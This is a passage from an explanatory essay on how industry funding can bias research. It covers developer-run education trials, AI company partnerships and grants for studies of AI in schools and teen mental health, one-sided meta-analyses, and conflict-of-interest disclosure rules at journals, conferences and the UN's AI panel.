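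Rating systems can reward companies that run several trials and release only the favourable ones. Evidence for ESSA, a website run by Johns Hopkins University, rates programmes under the Every Student Succeeds Act, the 2015 law that ties some school funding to evidence. Its *Standards and Procedures* (2024) allowed a programme to get the top rating with one good randomised trial of at least 350 students that found a statistically significant benefit on at least one outcome. A programme with no effect has roughly a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit in any one trial with a single outcome. Over ten such trials, the chance of at least one significant benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. The website averages effect sizes over all the eligible studies it finds, but it can't include a trial that the company never released.

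Independent researchers also leave some results unpublished. Robert Slavin, one of Wolf's co-authors, reported in HuffPost that clearinghouse studies show average effects of 0.19 on independent tests, about three times the 0.06 in publicly commissioned trials, whose sponsors publish them regardless of the result. Part of that difference comes from study size, since small trials show effects about twice as large as big ones. Some of it probably also comes from results that academics and companies didn't publish. Unpublished results can contribute to the developer effect only to the extent that the two groups differ in what they leave out.

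Wolf and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publicly state their study design and the outcomes they will measure before the study begins. A professional society for education researchers opened a registry in 2018. The registry makes an unpublished trial easier to notice, but only if the developer registered it.

### Tests written by the developer

A developer's own test can match the programme too closely. Suppose a vocabulary programme teaches 40 words over a term. A test of those words will show a large benefit, while a state reading test, which may include only one or two of them, will show almost none. Both results are accurate, but schools are judged on the state test.

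Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) also used clearinghouse data, to measure how much a study's results depend on the type of test used. Their sample had 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral, and covered reading, science and maths subjects, and behaviour. Effects were larger on tests written by the programme's developer or the study's own researchers than on independent tests, which included both broad and narrow ones. Differences in study quality, students, type of programme or how faithfully schools followed it didn't explain the gap. Wolf and Harbatkin conclude that the two kinds of test measure things that overlap only slightly.

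*Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) cites estimates that, within the same study, effects are 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations larger on tests the researchers developed than on independent tests. Gilbert and Soland's own estimate of this gap is 0.14, based on 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials, in which the average effect on independent tests was 0.10. Most of those trials used only one kind of test, so the gap could partly reflect other differences between trials.

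Gilbert and Soland had students' answers to individual questions, which let them look for a cause of the gap. Effects were larger where the programme helped much more on some questions than on others. Allowing for this explained about 15% of the gap, reducing it from 0.14 to 0.12. In one vocabulary trial with an average effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3. The programme reportedly hadn't taught that word directly, so deliberate teaching to the test doesn't explain every odd result.

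Nobody needs company money to write a flattering test, and many of these tests came from academics. Test choice can therefore explain the developer effect only to the extent that developers' studies use such tests more often. Suppose the independent average is 0.20 and the developer average 0.34, a gap of 0.14, and that developers' studies use non-independent tests for 20 percentage points more of their outcomes:

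| Extra effect on non-independent tests | Contribution to the gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Gilbert and Soland, adjusted) | 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 | 17% |
| 0.24 (Wolf and Harbatkin, low) | 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 | 34% |
| 0.32 (Wolf and Harbatkin, high) | 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 | 46% |

Even with the highest estimate, such tests would explain the whole gap only if developers used them for at least 44 percentage points more of their outcomes. Test choice probably explains an important part of the developer effect, but not all of it. It would explain less if the controls behind the 1.7 figure already accounted for the type of test.

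Evidence for ESSA excludes all tests made by researchers or developers. This prevents inflated scores, but a broad test can miss a real improvement in the skill that a programme was meant to teach. A school that wants students to understand fractions, for example, may learn more from a good fractions test than from a general maths score. Studies could report results from both kinds of test separately, so that readers can see whether a gain on the narrow test carries over to the broad one.

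### Favourable samples and extra support

Developers can also improve a result by leaving out students who did badly. The reading specialist Timothy Shanahan has described a study that excluded struggling students from the treatment group if they didn't finish the programme, but kept similar students in the control group. Suppose a programme has no effect, and the 10 of its 50 students who drop out score one standard deviation below the group's average. The other 40 must then score an average of 0.25 standard deviations above it. If the researchers exclude the 10 dropouts but no one from the control group, the programme appears to raise scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

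Wolf found differences of this kind when she compared studies side by side. One developer study, for example, excluded some students after randomly assigning them to the programme. These are only examples, so they don't show how much of the gap such exclusions explain.

The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Evidence, Rigor, and the Race to Market* (2026) describes education technology's "five percent problem", a term coined by Laurence Holt, an adviser at an education non-profit. Companies often advertise the gains of the small fraction of students who use a product as much as the developer recommends, and ignore everyone else. The students who use it that much may have been more motivated to begin with, and a product that only a few students use as recommended isn't much help to a school. Evidence for ESSA requires studies to count every student who received any of the programme.

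Closer support during a trial differs from other explanations for developers' better results because the benefit to students is real. A developer's staff know the programme well, and may train teachers more thoroughly or solve problems faster than they could for ordinary customers. A school that buys the programme may not get the same support, so Evidence for ESSA rejects studies with help that schools couldn't reproduce, such as a graduate student in every class.

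The 2021 review *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* found significantly larger reductions in bullying when a programme's developer took part in the evaluation. The reviewers suggest that developers may be biased towards confirming what they expect, but also that they may deliver the programme better. An independent team could separate these two explanations by evaluating a programme both with and without the developer's help in the classroom.

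### Comparisons since 2023

Some newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion* (2025) compared evaluators by whether they had helped to design or deliver the programme under study. Across 52 trials, independent evaluators found the smallest effects, averaging 0.055, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The review covers programmes to prevent suspensions and expulsions, most of which are quite unlike a commercial reading app.

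Researchers could repeat Wolf's work more fully using the What Works Clearinghouse's *Data from Study Reviews*, where anyone can download the findings of every study that meets the clearinghouse's standards. They would still have to find out who paid for each study, which took Wolf many enquiries.

A repeat could also separate running a study from paying for it, which Wolf and colleagues combined. Hiring an independent evaluator might solve the problem if inflated results come mainly from the developer's own staff, but not if a company's money inflates results even when outsiders do all the work. One current trial separates the roles differently. Paloma is testing its learning app in two large urban school districts with a grant from the funder Accelerate, which also paired the company with the research organisation WestEd to help design the study and analyse the data. Paloma is therefore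 not the study's only funder or analyst.

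## AI company money in research on classrooms and teenagers

School districts are making opposite decisions about AI on very little evidence. Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, while New York and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). Because strong studies are so scarce, the few that companies run or pay for can make up much of the evidence schools have.

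SCALE, an education research group at Stanford University, keeps a repository of papers on AI in schools. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 20 of the repository's more than 800 papers had strong evidence that a tool itself caused changes in how students or teachers performed. It found no high-quality causal study of students in US schools. Much of the research dealt with adults, took place outside the United States or lasted as little as 20 minutes.

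### Five studies of US school students

The count has since risen. In SCALE's November update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues added 32 strong papers from the 868 that had entered the repository since the first review, for a total of 52. Five of the new papers cover tools that students used in US schools:

| What the researchers studied | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learn Your Way, an AI textbook from Google, against a digital textbook | 58 in high school | Higher scores immediately and 3 to 7 days later |
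| Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool, against standard lessons in Tennessee | 2,045 in grade 6 | About 8 points higher on the state test |
| Coursemojo against standard lessons in Texas | 2,771 in grade 6 | 10.5 points higher on the state test, no difference on another test |
| A maths practice platform with and without an AI tutor | 6,997 in grades 6 to 8 | Slower practice and no overall gain on a later test |
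| Maths problems that are easy or hard to paste into a chatbot, before and after ChatGPT's release | 3.2 million interactions, grade 5 to college | About 25% lower odds of a correct answer on the easy-to-paste problems in supervised tests |

The three favourable studies compare a product with ordinary teaching materials. The least favourable one examines students using ChatGPT to avoid work, a topic few chatbot makers would have reason to fund. Five studies are far too few to reveal a pattern, but they illustrate why an agenda effect matters to schools. Someone who read only the product tests would form a much more favourable view of AI in classrooms.

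The five studies also differ in quality. Coursemojo's results come from state tests, so the company can't have raised them by writing its own questions. But the tool wasn't assigned at random, and the schools that adopted it may have differed from the others in other ways. The Learn Your Way trial was randomised but had only 58 students. In a trial that small, a difference between the groups normally has to exceed about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a significant result is likely to overstate the true effect.

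SCALE's own method has a small link to an AI company, because its researchers used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to screen 185 candidate papers for quality. Gemini rejected 104 of them, and the researchers read only the 81 that passed, plus 16 that had skipped the screening. Nothing suggests that Gemini favoured Google's trials, but screening the same papers with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

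### SCALE's partners and funders

SCALE also works with OpenAI. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a "Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite" that the company created with SCALE and the University of Tartu in Estonia. SCALE carries the announcement on its own website, so the partnership is public, but it is less clear whether OpenAI pays SCALE for the work. Joint work can be a disclosable tie even without payment, as it was for the academics in Meta's election project.

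The suite is meant to track how students change over months or years of using AI. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reports that the suite covers persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, as well as how the model behaves and how learners interact with it. A randomised trial of the suite is under way. Tartu and Stanford are also working on a study of 20,000 students in Estonia, where OpenAI has supplied a version of ChatGPT to universities and secondary schools. Other governments, including those of Greece, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, are joining the same programme. OpenAI says their deployments start with research partnerships that use the suite.

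OpenAI is therefore helping to design the measures used to judge its own product. The choice of measure could matter a lot, because Walker and colleagues found that students often enjoy learning with AI more but don't learn more. A tool might appear successful in a study that measured motivation but show no benefit in one that used an unaided exam. A similar problem can arise when developers write their own reading tests, though a university partner makes it less likely here.

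Long-term effects are the largest gap in the evidence, and hardly anyone besides OpenAI can fill it. Walker and colleagues found no study that could show whether learning gains last. Following thousands of students for years is expensive, and only OpenAI has full records of what they typed. OpenAI says it will make its suite of measures broadly available after testing it, which would let researchers with no company ties use the suite and add their own measures.

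The partnership hasn't obviously made SCALE's reviews more favourable to AI. Both reviews report that students who use AI to produce their work can learn less, a finding unfavourable to ChatGPT. Any effect of the partnership is more likely to be on what SCALE studies next than on how it summarises other people's trials.

Several leading groups combine company partnerships with foundation money. OpenAI's Learning Lab, a research network on AI in education, includes Arizona State University, University College London's Knowledge Lab and the MIT Media Lab. According to Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, the lab's first meeting led to work with Cornell's National Tutoring Observatory. The observatory also won a grant from a programme that the education non-profit Digital Promise (2026) runs with money from the Gates, Walton and Overdeck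 foundations, among others. SCALE's parent body, the Stanford Accelerator for Learning, worked with Google Research to design a game for teenagers about AI.

A foundation with no chatbot to sell can still assume that schools should use one. Gates Foundation's *Stanford University* (2025) records a two-year grant of about $1.9 million to Stanford "to accelerate the design and adoption" of AI maths tutoring. The research might well find that some AI tutors don't work, but adoption is already a stated goal of the grant. The record doesn't say which Stanford group received the money.

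### Trials by the makers of the tools

At least three of SCALE's 52 papers have the tool's maker among their authors. Google's education team ran the studies for two of them with partner organisations. In a British trial with 165 students, an AI tutor drafted messages and human tutors checked each one before sending it. Students with the AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors alone, and better on new topics. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 used Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, and their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with students in standard lessons.

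The gain in Google's trial, 0.258 standard deviations, would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. If the trial overstated the benefit as much as the average developer study in the comparison by Wolf and colleagues, an independent trial would find a gain of about 0.258 ÷ 1.7 = 0.15, or the 56th percentile. This estimate is rough because the comparison predates AI tutors and a single trial may overstate the benefit by more or less than the average. Some of the gain may also have come from a better-organised lesson, since the students with Gemini worked in pairs, followed objectives their teachers had set and took part in class discussions.

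The third trial tested Flourish, a generative AI app that coaches people on their well-being. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) declare in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* that two of the authors are employees and board members of the company that makes the app, and that a third advises the company and holds shares. The other three authors, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts. This protects the data better than having the company's staff collect them, but the people who design and write up a study can also influence its conclusions.

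The trial gave 486 undergraduates either the app or no extra support for six weeks. The app improved resilience and belonging and reduced loneliness, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. To their credit, the company's researchers published the disappointing results along with the good ones. But because the comparison group had no app, the trial can't show whether the AI coaching mattered or whether any daily check-in would have worked as well.

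Readers of SCALE's November review wouldn't learn most of this, because its summary tables list each study's authors, design, sample and result, but not its funder. Google's role is easy to spot because the company's name appears among the authors, but the Flourish trial is listed under the lead author's surname, with no mention of the company. A column for funding and employment would solve the problem, and SCALE's researchers already read every included paper closely enough to fill it in.

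Company-run trials are still more informative than the evidence most sellers offer. EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, looked at 10 providers that had added AI features to their products. Only one had third-party evidence that the features improved learning (Apfel, 2026, *EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*). A trade association replied that the research "just may not be there yet" for some companies. Trials from before the AI features were added are weak evidence, because students may use a product quite differently once it can answer their questions.

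### OpenAI's grants on mental health and teenagers

OpenAI also pays outside researchers directly. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in December and drew more than 1,000 entries in under three weeks. Nine months later, *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. The company funds both programs itself, not through its charitable foundation. The second call appeared three weeks after the company launched ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*), so the findings could affect the new product's reputation.

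| Point of control | Mental health grants | Teenager grants |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | OpenAI suggests topics; applicants propose projects | The same, but OpenAI favours projects that complement its own research and may prefer studies of ChatGPT |
| Picking the recipients | A panel of internal researchers and experts | A panel of internal experts and advisers |
| Holding the data | OpenAI offers money but no usage records | The same |
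| Publishing | Papers are one of several possible outputs | OpenAI encourages publication but doesn't require it |
| Disclosing the tie | OpenAI notified the winners without naming them | Applicants must declare financial ties; there seems to be no public list of winners |

OpenAI's terms for the teenager grants include a criterion called "independence and credibility", under which reviewers consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. The criterion is a good one, but OpenAI's own panel applies it. The company could have let an outside body decide, as it did when it contributed to the Alignment Project after that fund had collected its applications.

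Fit with OpenAI's internal research is another of the ten criteria. It may be meant simply to prevent duplication, but it also makes an applicant's chances depend partly on an agenda that only OpenAI's staff can see in full. A project on a topic the company would rather avoid could score badly without anyone objecting to the topic.

Every recipient of an OpenAI grant for research on teenagers must send the company a final report, and an interim update in early 2027 that includes early findings where appropriate. OpenAI will therefore see all the results, including any that researchers choose not to publish. If researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no benefit, the published studies will look too favourable, as can happen when developers shelve unsuccessful trials. The published studies could also look too unfavourable, because a journal or newspaper might be more interested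 in an OpenAI-funded study that found harm.

The call doesn't give OpenAI a veto over publication, but recipients may have to sign a grant agreement, and the call doesn't include its terms. Two months later, OpenAI accepted clearer conditions when it pledged $2 million to an international research network on children and AI. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the network's charter leaves research teams in control of their conclusions and provides for publishing negative or inconclusive results. OpenAI could adopt the same two rules for the teenager grants without changing anything else.

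OpenAI has named recipients in a smaller programme, the *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant*, which offered €500,000 to charities and research organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This makes it harder to explain why it hasn't named recipients in its larger ones. The organisations in the region whose youth projects OpenAI lists include a United Nations institute that supports AI literacy for teachers. That work may raise demand for AI tools, but it isn't research on whether they help.

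### Questions that the grants invite

OpenAI (2025) listed nine example topics on the application page for the mental health grants. They include how people express distress in different cultures and languages, whether slang gets past a model's safeguards, how a chatbot should adjust its tone for teenagers, and how it could comfort people who are grieving. Some of these topics could produce findings that embarrass the company, such as documented cases of safeguards failing in less common languages.

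Most of the examples nevertheless concern how the model should recognise or respond to distress in someone who is already experiencing it. None directly addresses whether months of heavy use make people lonelier or more delusional, although the request for users' views on what feels harmful comes close. OpenAI said proposals could go beyond the list. It also asked for datasets, tests and other outputs that could inform its own safety work, which are better suited to studying how to improve a chatbot than whether someone should be using one.

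The teenager call is broader, covering friendships, family relationships, identity and self-esteem. It invites research on how AI might affect teenagers' lives, for good or bad. The call gives learning much less attention than social and emotional development, perhaps because OpenAI studies learning through its other partnerships. It does not cover children under 13.

Neither call lists questions about how AI companies make money from their users, such as whether a company gains when a lonely teenager spends longer talking to its chatbot. The teenager call requires researchers to protect participants' privacy but doesn't list the data that AI companies collect about teenagers as a topic. Researchers could still propose these topics under the general headings. Without seeing the rejected applications, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether such proposals were rejected or whether researchers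 expected rejection and never submitted them.

At least one award from the mental health programme is traceable. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test that measures chatbot behaviours linked to users' delusions, acknowledges support from the programme and from Google. Its researchers also had money from the US National Science Foundation and several fellowships. The subject is about as uncomfortable for a chatbot company as any on the list, so OpenAI evidently didn't limit its grants to flattering topics.

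The acknowledgements also offer evidence on redirection. In them, the researchers thank participants for sharing private conversations, and a support group for putting them in touch with participants for "the original study". The team had apparently been working on delusions before this paper, which fits selection better than redirection. The conversations also came from users rather than from OpenAI, which holds far more of them.

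Lack of access to such records was a main complaint when OpenAI announced the mental health grants. In an article that UC Riverside (2025) republished in part, researchers in developmental psychology and AI called the programme "grantwashing", meaning that a company spends a trivial sum on research that can't succeed because the company withholds what the research needs. They pointed out that the grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. OpenAI announced the grants a week after its lawyers denied in court that the company was to blame for a teenager's suicide.

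Whether the grants are too small depends on the type of study. A hundred thousand dollars can pay for a test like DelusionEval, which needs conversations and computing time, but not for a clinical study that follows hundreds of vulnerable people and provides care for those at risk. Small grants therefore lead researchers to test models rather than follow people, much as short fellowships do in AI safety. OpenAI also received more than 1,000 entries for its mental health grants, and could have funded only 20 of them at the full $100,000 each.

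OpenAI raised the maximum for the teenager grants to $1 million, well above the federal median. That largely answers the objection about size, though the $5 million total would cover only five grants at that level. The increase doesn't address the objection about data. Researchers can ask teenagers how much they use ChatGPT, but people often misjudge their own habits, and a survey can't show how the model replied. Anthropic's experiment with outside research groups suggests that a company can share aggregate results on such questions without exposing individual users.

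The timetable is also tight for research on development. OpenAI planned to notify winners by 13 November 2026 and wants an update by the end of March 2027, about four and a half months later. That favours projects that already have data over new studies with teenagers, although applicants set their own completion dates.

### 39 favourable meta-analyses

Research can become badly one-sided even without a sponsor. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate an overall effect. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech, a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws. Together, those 14 have more than 3,000 citations and gain about 200 a month.

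O'Neill found impossible statistics, references to papers that don't exist and studies that never measured learning. In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI outperformed students who had no study sessions. The result shows that studying helps, but a meta-analysis counted it as a benefit of AI. In another study, students felt less anxious after talking to a chatbot. A *Nature*-branded journal retracted one meta-analysis almost a year after publishing it, following a complaint from two Norwegian academics.

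Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objects to estimating one average effect for all uses of AI in education. She compares it to an average effect for all maths teaching, which would not help a school decide how to teach maths. An average over everything from essay feedback to video games would be hard to interpret even if each study were sound.

O'Neill also examined journals' calls for papers on AI in education and found that two-thirds specifically invited research on its benefits. Such calls can have a large effect on the published literature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers complete 300 studies, half of which find a benefit, and send 200 of them (100 favourable and 100 not) to journals with such calls. Those journals publish all the favourable studies and a quarter of the rest, while other journals publish everything they receive. Readers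 would then see 150 favourable studies and 75 unfavourable ones, so two-thirds of the published studies would be favourable, compared with half of those completed. A meta-analysis of the published studies would have the same bias even if it were done without mistakes.

There is no good evidence that company money caused any of this. Careless or hurried academics can make these errors without industry influence, and authors and editors have career reasons to prefer a positive result on a fashionable topic. Gaudeau and colleagues found that only 20 of 204 papers in a related field, language technology for education, acknowledged industry funding. If the share is similar here, direct sponsorship is too rare to explain why all 39 meta-analyses are favourable. Companies could still have contributed indirectly, for example through guest editors with industry ties or by declining to publish some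 trials. Someone could check for such ties by matching the editors of the one-sided calls with company records, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media research.

The case also shows a weakness in comparing company-funded studies with others. If both groups almost always report benefits, the gap between them will be close to zero and company money will look harmless, even though both groups might be badly biased. Wolf and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting from studies that had met demanding standards. O'Neill is taking a similar approach in his own meta-analysis of 44 well-designed experiments, and the results so far are much less optimistic than those of the 39.

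### Commissioned evaluations and public money

Accelerate, the non-profit that helped fund the trial of Paloma's learning app, is trying to prevent disappointing results from going unpublished. During the 2025–26 school year, it commissioned evaluations of AI tools that followed about 21,000 students in 14 states. It chose products that schools were already using and paired each company with an independent research partner. In September 2026, Accelerate promised to publish a summary of every study over the following months, whatever the result. The companies and school districts had agreed to this before they knew the results.

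This arrangement separates funding, data analysis and publication, which a developer normally controls. A company can't run several trials and release only the best one. But companies that expected to do badly may have declined to take part, so even a complete set of results would probably make AI tools in general look better than they are. Accelerate's studies also compare students who used a tool with similar students who didn't, without assigning it at random. If the keener students used it more, some of the apparent benefit may come from their motivation. Other researchers also can't check the analysis from a synopsis, as they could from a full report with data.

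Accelerate's announcement shows how hard it is to stay neutral about a product that is being tested. It quotes a teacher who saw "tremendous growth" with one tool and administrators who insist their schools must have another. The next paragraph says that a popular tool doesn't necessarily improve learning, but a company could use those quotations in an advertisement long before the results come out.

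Foundations have also paid for shared resources that any researcher can use. The first grants from Digital Promise's programme funded a public ranking of speech recognition software in schools and a dataset at Stanford for testing AI tutors, among other projects. These resources make it harder for a company to be the only one evaluating its own product. But they mostly evaluate the software, and schools still need trials that test students.

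Government money is the obvious alternative to company funding. *We Need Research on AI in Schools. The Feds Should Fund It* (Langreo, 2026) covers an October report that calls on the federal government to pay for such research. The report came after the Trump administration cancelled contracts worth about $900 million at the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, in February 2025 and laid off most of the institute's staff the next month.

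OpenAI's three research grant pledges and its youth programme for Europe, the Middle East and Africa add up to less than $10 million, around a hundredth of the value of the cancelled contracts. Those contracts ran for several years and covered much more than AI, so the two sums aren't directly comparable, but company grants on this scale can't replace the lost research. They can still have more influence than before, because researchers who have lost federal grants have fewer places to apply. The cuts may therefore increase redirection even if AI companies don't spend more.

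Public funders have preferences too. A government that wants AI in every classroom could favour research on how to introduce it over research on whether to do so. But a federal agency doesn't earn more when a trial succeeds, and it can require grantees to register their studies and publish the results. It could also pay for the studies that companies have the least reason to fund, such as tests of what students can still do a year after they stop using an AI tutor.

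## Conflict-of-interest rules and what they miss

A researcher who takes company money may have to declare it to a journal, a conference, a university or a government agency. Each decides for itself what counts as a tie and how far back to look, and nearly all rely on the researcher to report it. Much AI safety work falls outside these rules because it appears as preprints, blog posts and company reports, where disclosure is largely up to the author.

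### Journals

Authors must declare industry ties going back five years at *Science*, four at *PNAS* and three at *Nature*, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, whose search of social media research found that many authors don't declare them. Their source for *Nature* is *Competing Interests*, a general policy of its publisher, Springer Nature, which counts the three years back from the start of the work, not from publication. If a study takes two years from start to publication, its authors must therefore declare ties from the five years before publication. They must also declare older ties that "could reasonably be perceived as influencing the submitted work", which leaves a difficult judgement to the person with the conflict.

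The non-profit publisher PLOS asks for disclosure of ties from the past five years, and of older ties if they are relevant. PLOS's *Competing Interests* covers professional and personal interests as well as financial ones. It is also unusually clear about penalties. An editor can immediately reject a paper over an undeclared interest, and PLOS can post a public notice if the interest is discovered after publication.

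The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* suits AI research better than most conflict-of-interest rules. It requires authors in the association's journals to name any interested party that gave them at least $10,000 in total over the past three years. In-kind support such as access to data counts, so computing credits presumably do too. If a non-disclosure agreement covers the support, the author must mention the agreement and reveal as much as it allows.

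Journals rarely check competing-interest declarations. In their article on the risks of industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that few formal mechanisms exist to verify them, even after publication. They found several papers that named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests, a contradiction an editor could catch by reading the paper.

Reviewers and editors face separate rules, which often focus on their ties to the authors. Under PNAS rules archived in 2020, academy members who chose the reviewers for their own papers had to avoid anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the past 48 months. They also had to check reviewers for competing interests in general. A reviewer and an author who both had Meta grants but had never worked together would have passed the first check, and the second would have revealed their shared funder only if someone had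 thought to ask about it.

### Conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where the rules vary even more. Since 2020, NeurIPS has required authors to declare the funding for their work and any related financial interests. The 2020 guidance covered the 36 months before submission. The declaration appears in the published paper's acknowledgements, but authors leave these out of the version for reviewers because review is anonymous.

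ICML, another leading machine learning conference, has been less strict. Under its paper template, the final version "usually should" include acknowledgements, typically thanking funding agencies and corporate sponsors, but authors aren't asked about earlier grants or jobs. The organisation behind the ACL conferences on language processing doesn't require authors to declare conflicts, as Bosten and Kleinberg noted in their count of company affiliations.

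Conferences also have financial ties to industry. FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the company's ethical AI team. Outsiders often can't tell how much a sponsor pays, because some conferences list only sponsors' names and others use levels such as "Platinum". At one 2021 database conference, Platinum sponsorship covered anything from $16,000 to $31,999, according to Princeton CITP.

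### Rules for publicly funded research

The US rule for federally funded health research (42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F) relies less on the researcher's own judgement. Researchers must tell their institution if personal payments in the past year from a listed company related to their work, plus the value of any shares they hold in it, total more than $5,000. They must report shares of any value in a related unlisted company. The institution decides whether the interest could affect the research. If so, it has to manage the conflict, report it to the funding agency and give the public some details. If a researcher fails to report a conflict in time, the institution must review whether the conflict biased the research.

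Institutions can require disclosure from people other than laboratory scientists. The New York Academy of Sciences, for example, requires it from everyone who helps plan its externally funded activities, including people outside the academy.

The rule's main weakness for AI research is its focus on personal income. A company can give a university laboratory a million dollars without creating a reportable financial interest for the professor who runs it, even if the professor depends on the money to pay students. The rule also doesn't cover AI safety researchers who have no federal health funding.

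In education research, the US government addresses developers' conflicts of interest partly through study design. The Education Department's innovation grants require an evaluation by people who work independently of the programme's developers, though in coordination with them. But the What Works Clearinghouse, the government's archive, accepts good studies whoever ran them. A company that pays for its own trial can therefore have its results included without meeting the grants' condition.

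### One researcher, three ties

An invented case shows how much depends on the place of publication. In December 2026 a researcher submits a paper on how a listed company's chatbot affects teenagers. She began the work a year ago, partly with a federal health grant. She has three ties to the company:

- In June 2023, three and a half years ago, it gave her university laboratory an unrestricted gift of $50,000.
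- It now provides $8,000 of computing credits, which she used for this study.
- It paid her $7,000 for a fellowship in the summer of 2026.

| Rule | Gift | Credits | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* and PLOS (five years) | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| *PNAS* (four years) | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| Springer journals (three years before the work began) | Declare | Declare | Declare |
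| AEA journals ($10,000 over three years) | Too old | Declare | Declare |
| NeurIPS (36 months, under the 2020 guidance) | Too old | Declare | Declare |
| ICML | No rule on past ties | Customary to mention | No rule on past ties |
| ACL | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| US health research rule | Not personal income | Probably not personal income | Report to the university |
| Preprint or blog post | Up to her | Up to her | Up to her |

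Under Springer's rule, the gift counts because the laboratory received it two and a half years before the study began, within the three-year window, even though it is now three and a half years old. If she had started the study in July 2026, the gift would have been just over three years old at that point, and she would have had to decide whether it could look like an influence.

Neither the credits nor the fellowship reaches the economics journals' $10,000 threshold, but together they come to $15,000. The health rule covers only the fellowship, the smallest of the three ties. She could publish at any of the three AI conferences without mentioning the gift, which is the largest.

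### Five authors of an AI policy article

In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching regulation. Casper and colleagues found that five of them had company affiliations that the article didn't list. Joelle Pineau was then vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (Probabl). AI regulation could affect all of these companies.

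Casper and colleagues argue that a policymaker might have read the article very differently with this information. The only response they record is a disclaimer that appeared on the article in October 2024. It says several authors have affiliations besides their universities and that the piece reflects their personal views, but it doesn't say which authors or companies.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which seems too strong, because the company roles were public and anyone in AI research could have named most of them. But the article was for policymakers, who can't be expected to look up seventeen names. The vague disclaimer is also hard to defend, because by then the authors knew readers wanted the information, and a full list would have taken two lines.

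The omission doesn't show that any company influenced the argument. Twelve other people signed the same text, and it also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which companies might not welcome. Casper and colleagues have a stake in the debate too, since their own paper argues against waiting for more evidence. The case mainly shows that disclosure depends on where a text is published. The five would have had to declare these roles under a five-year rule like the one at *Science*, but the article appeared on its own website.

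### The UN's AI panel

The United Nations created a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year. Members serve in a personal capacity, but some work for AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists Joelle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, as a member. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict.

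The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026 without its members' declarations of interest. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. They stress that this isn't evidence of capture. They also object that the report warns about companies testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from those companies, without explaining how it corrects for the problem.

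In September, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", which is not an admission that anyone's judgement was biased.

The UN appears to have assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, such as having a member step aside from certain work (Kahl, 2026, *One Expert, Many Seats*). This is compatible with the complaint by Tucker and colleagues, because the UN can review declarations carefully without publishing them, which leaves outsiders having to trust the review.

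Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The founding resolution of the UN's AI panel didn't settle who would write such rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead, whereas the IPCC's member states decide its conflict-of-interest policy together.

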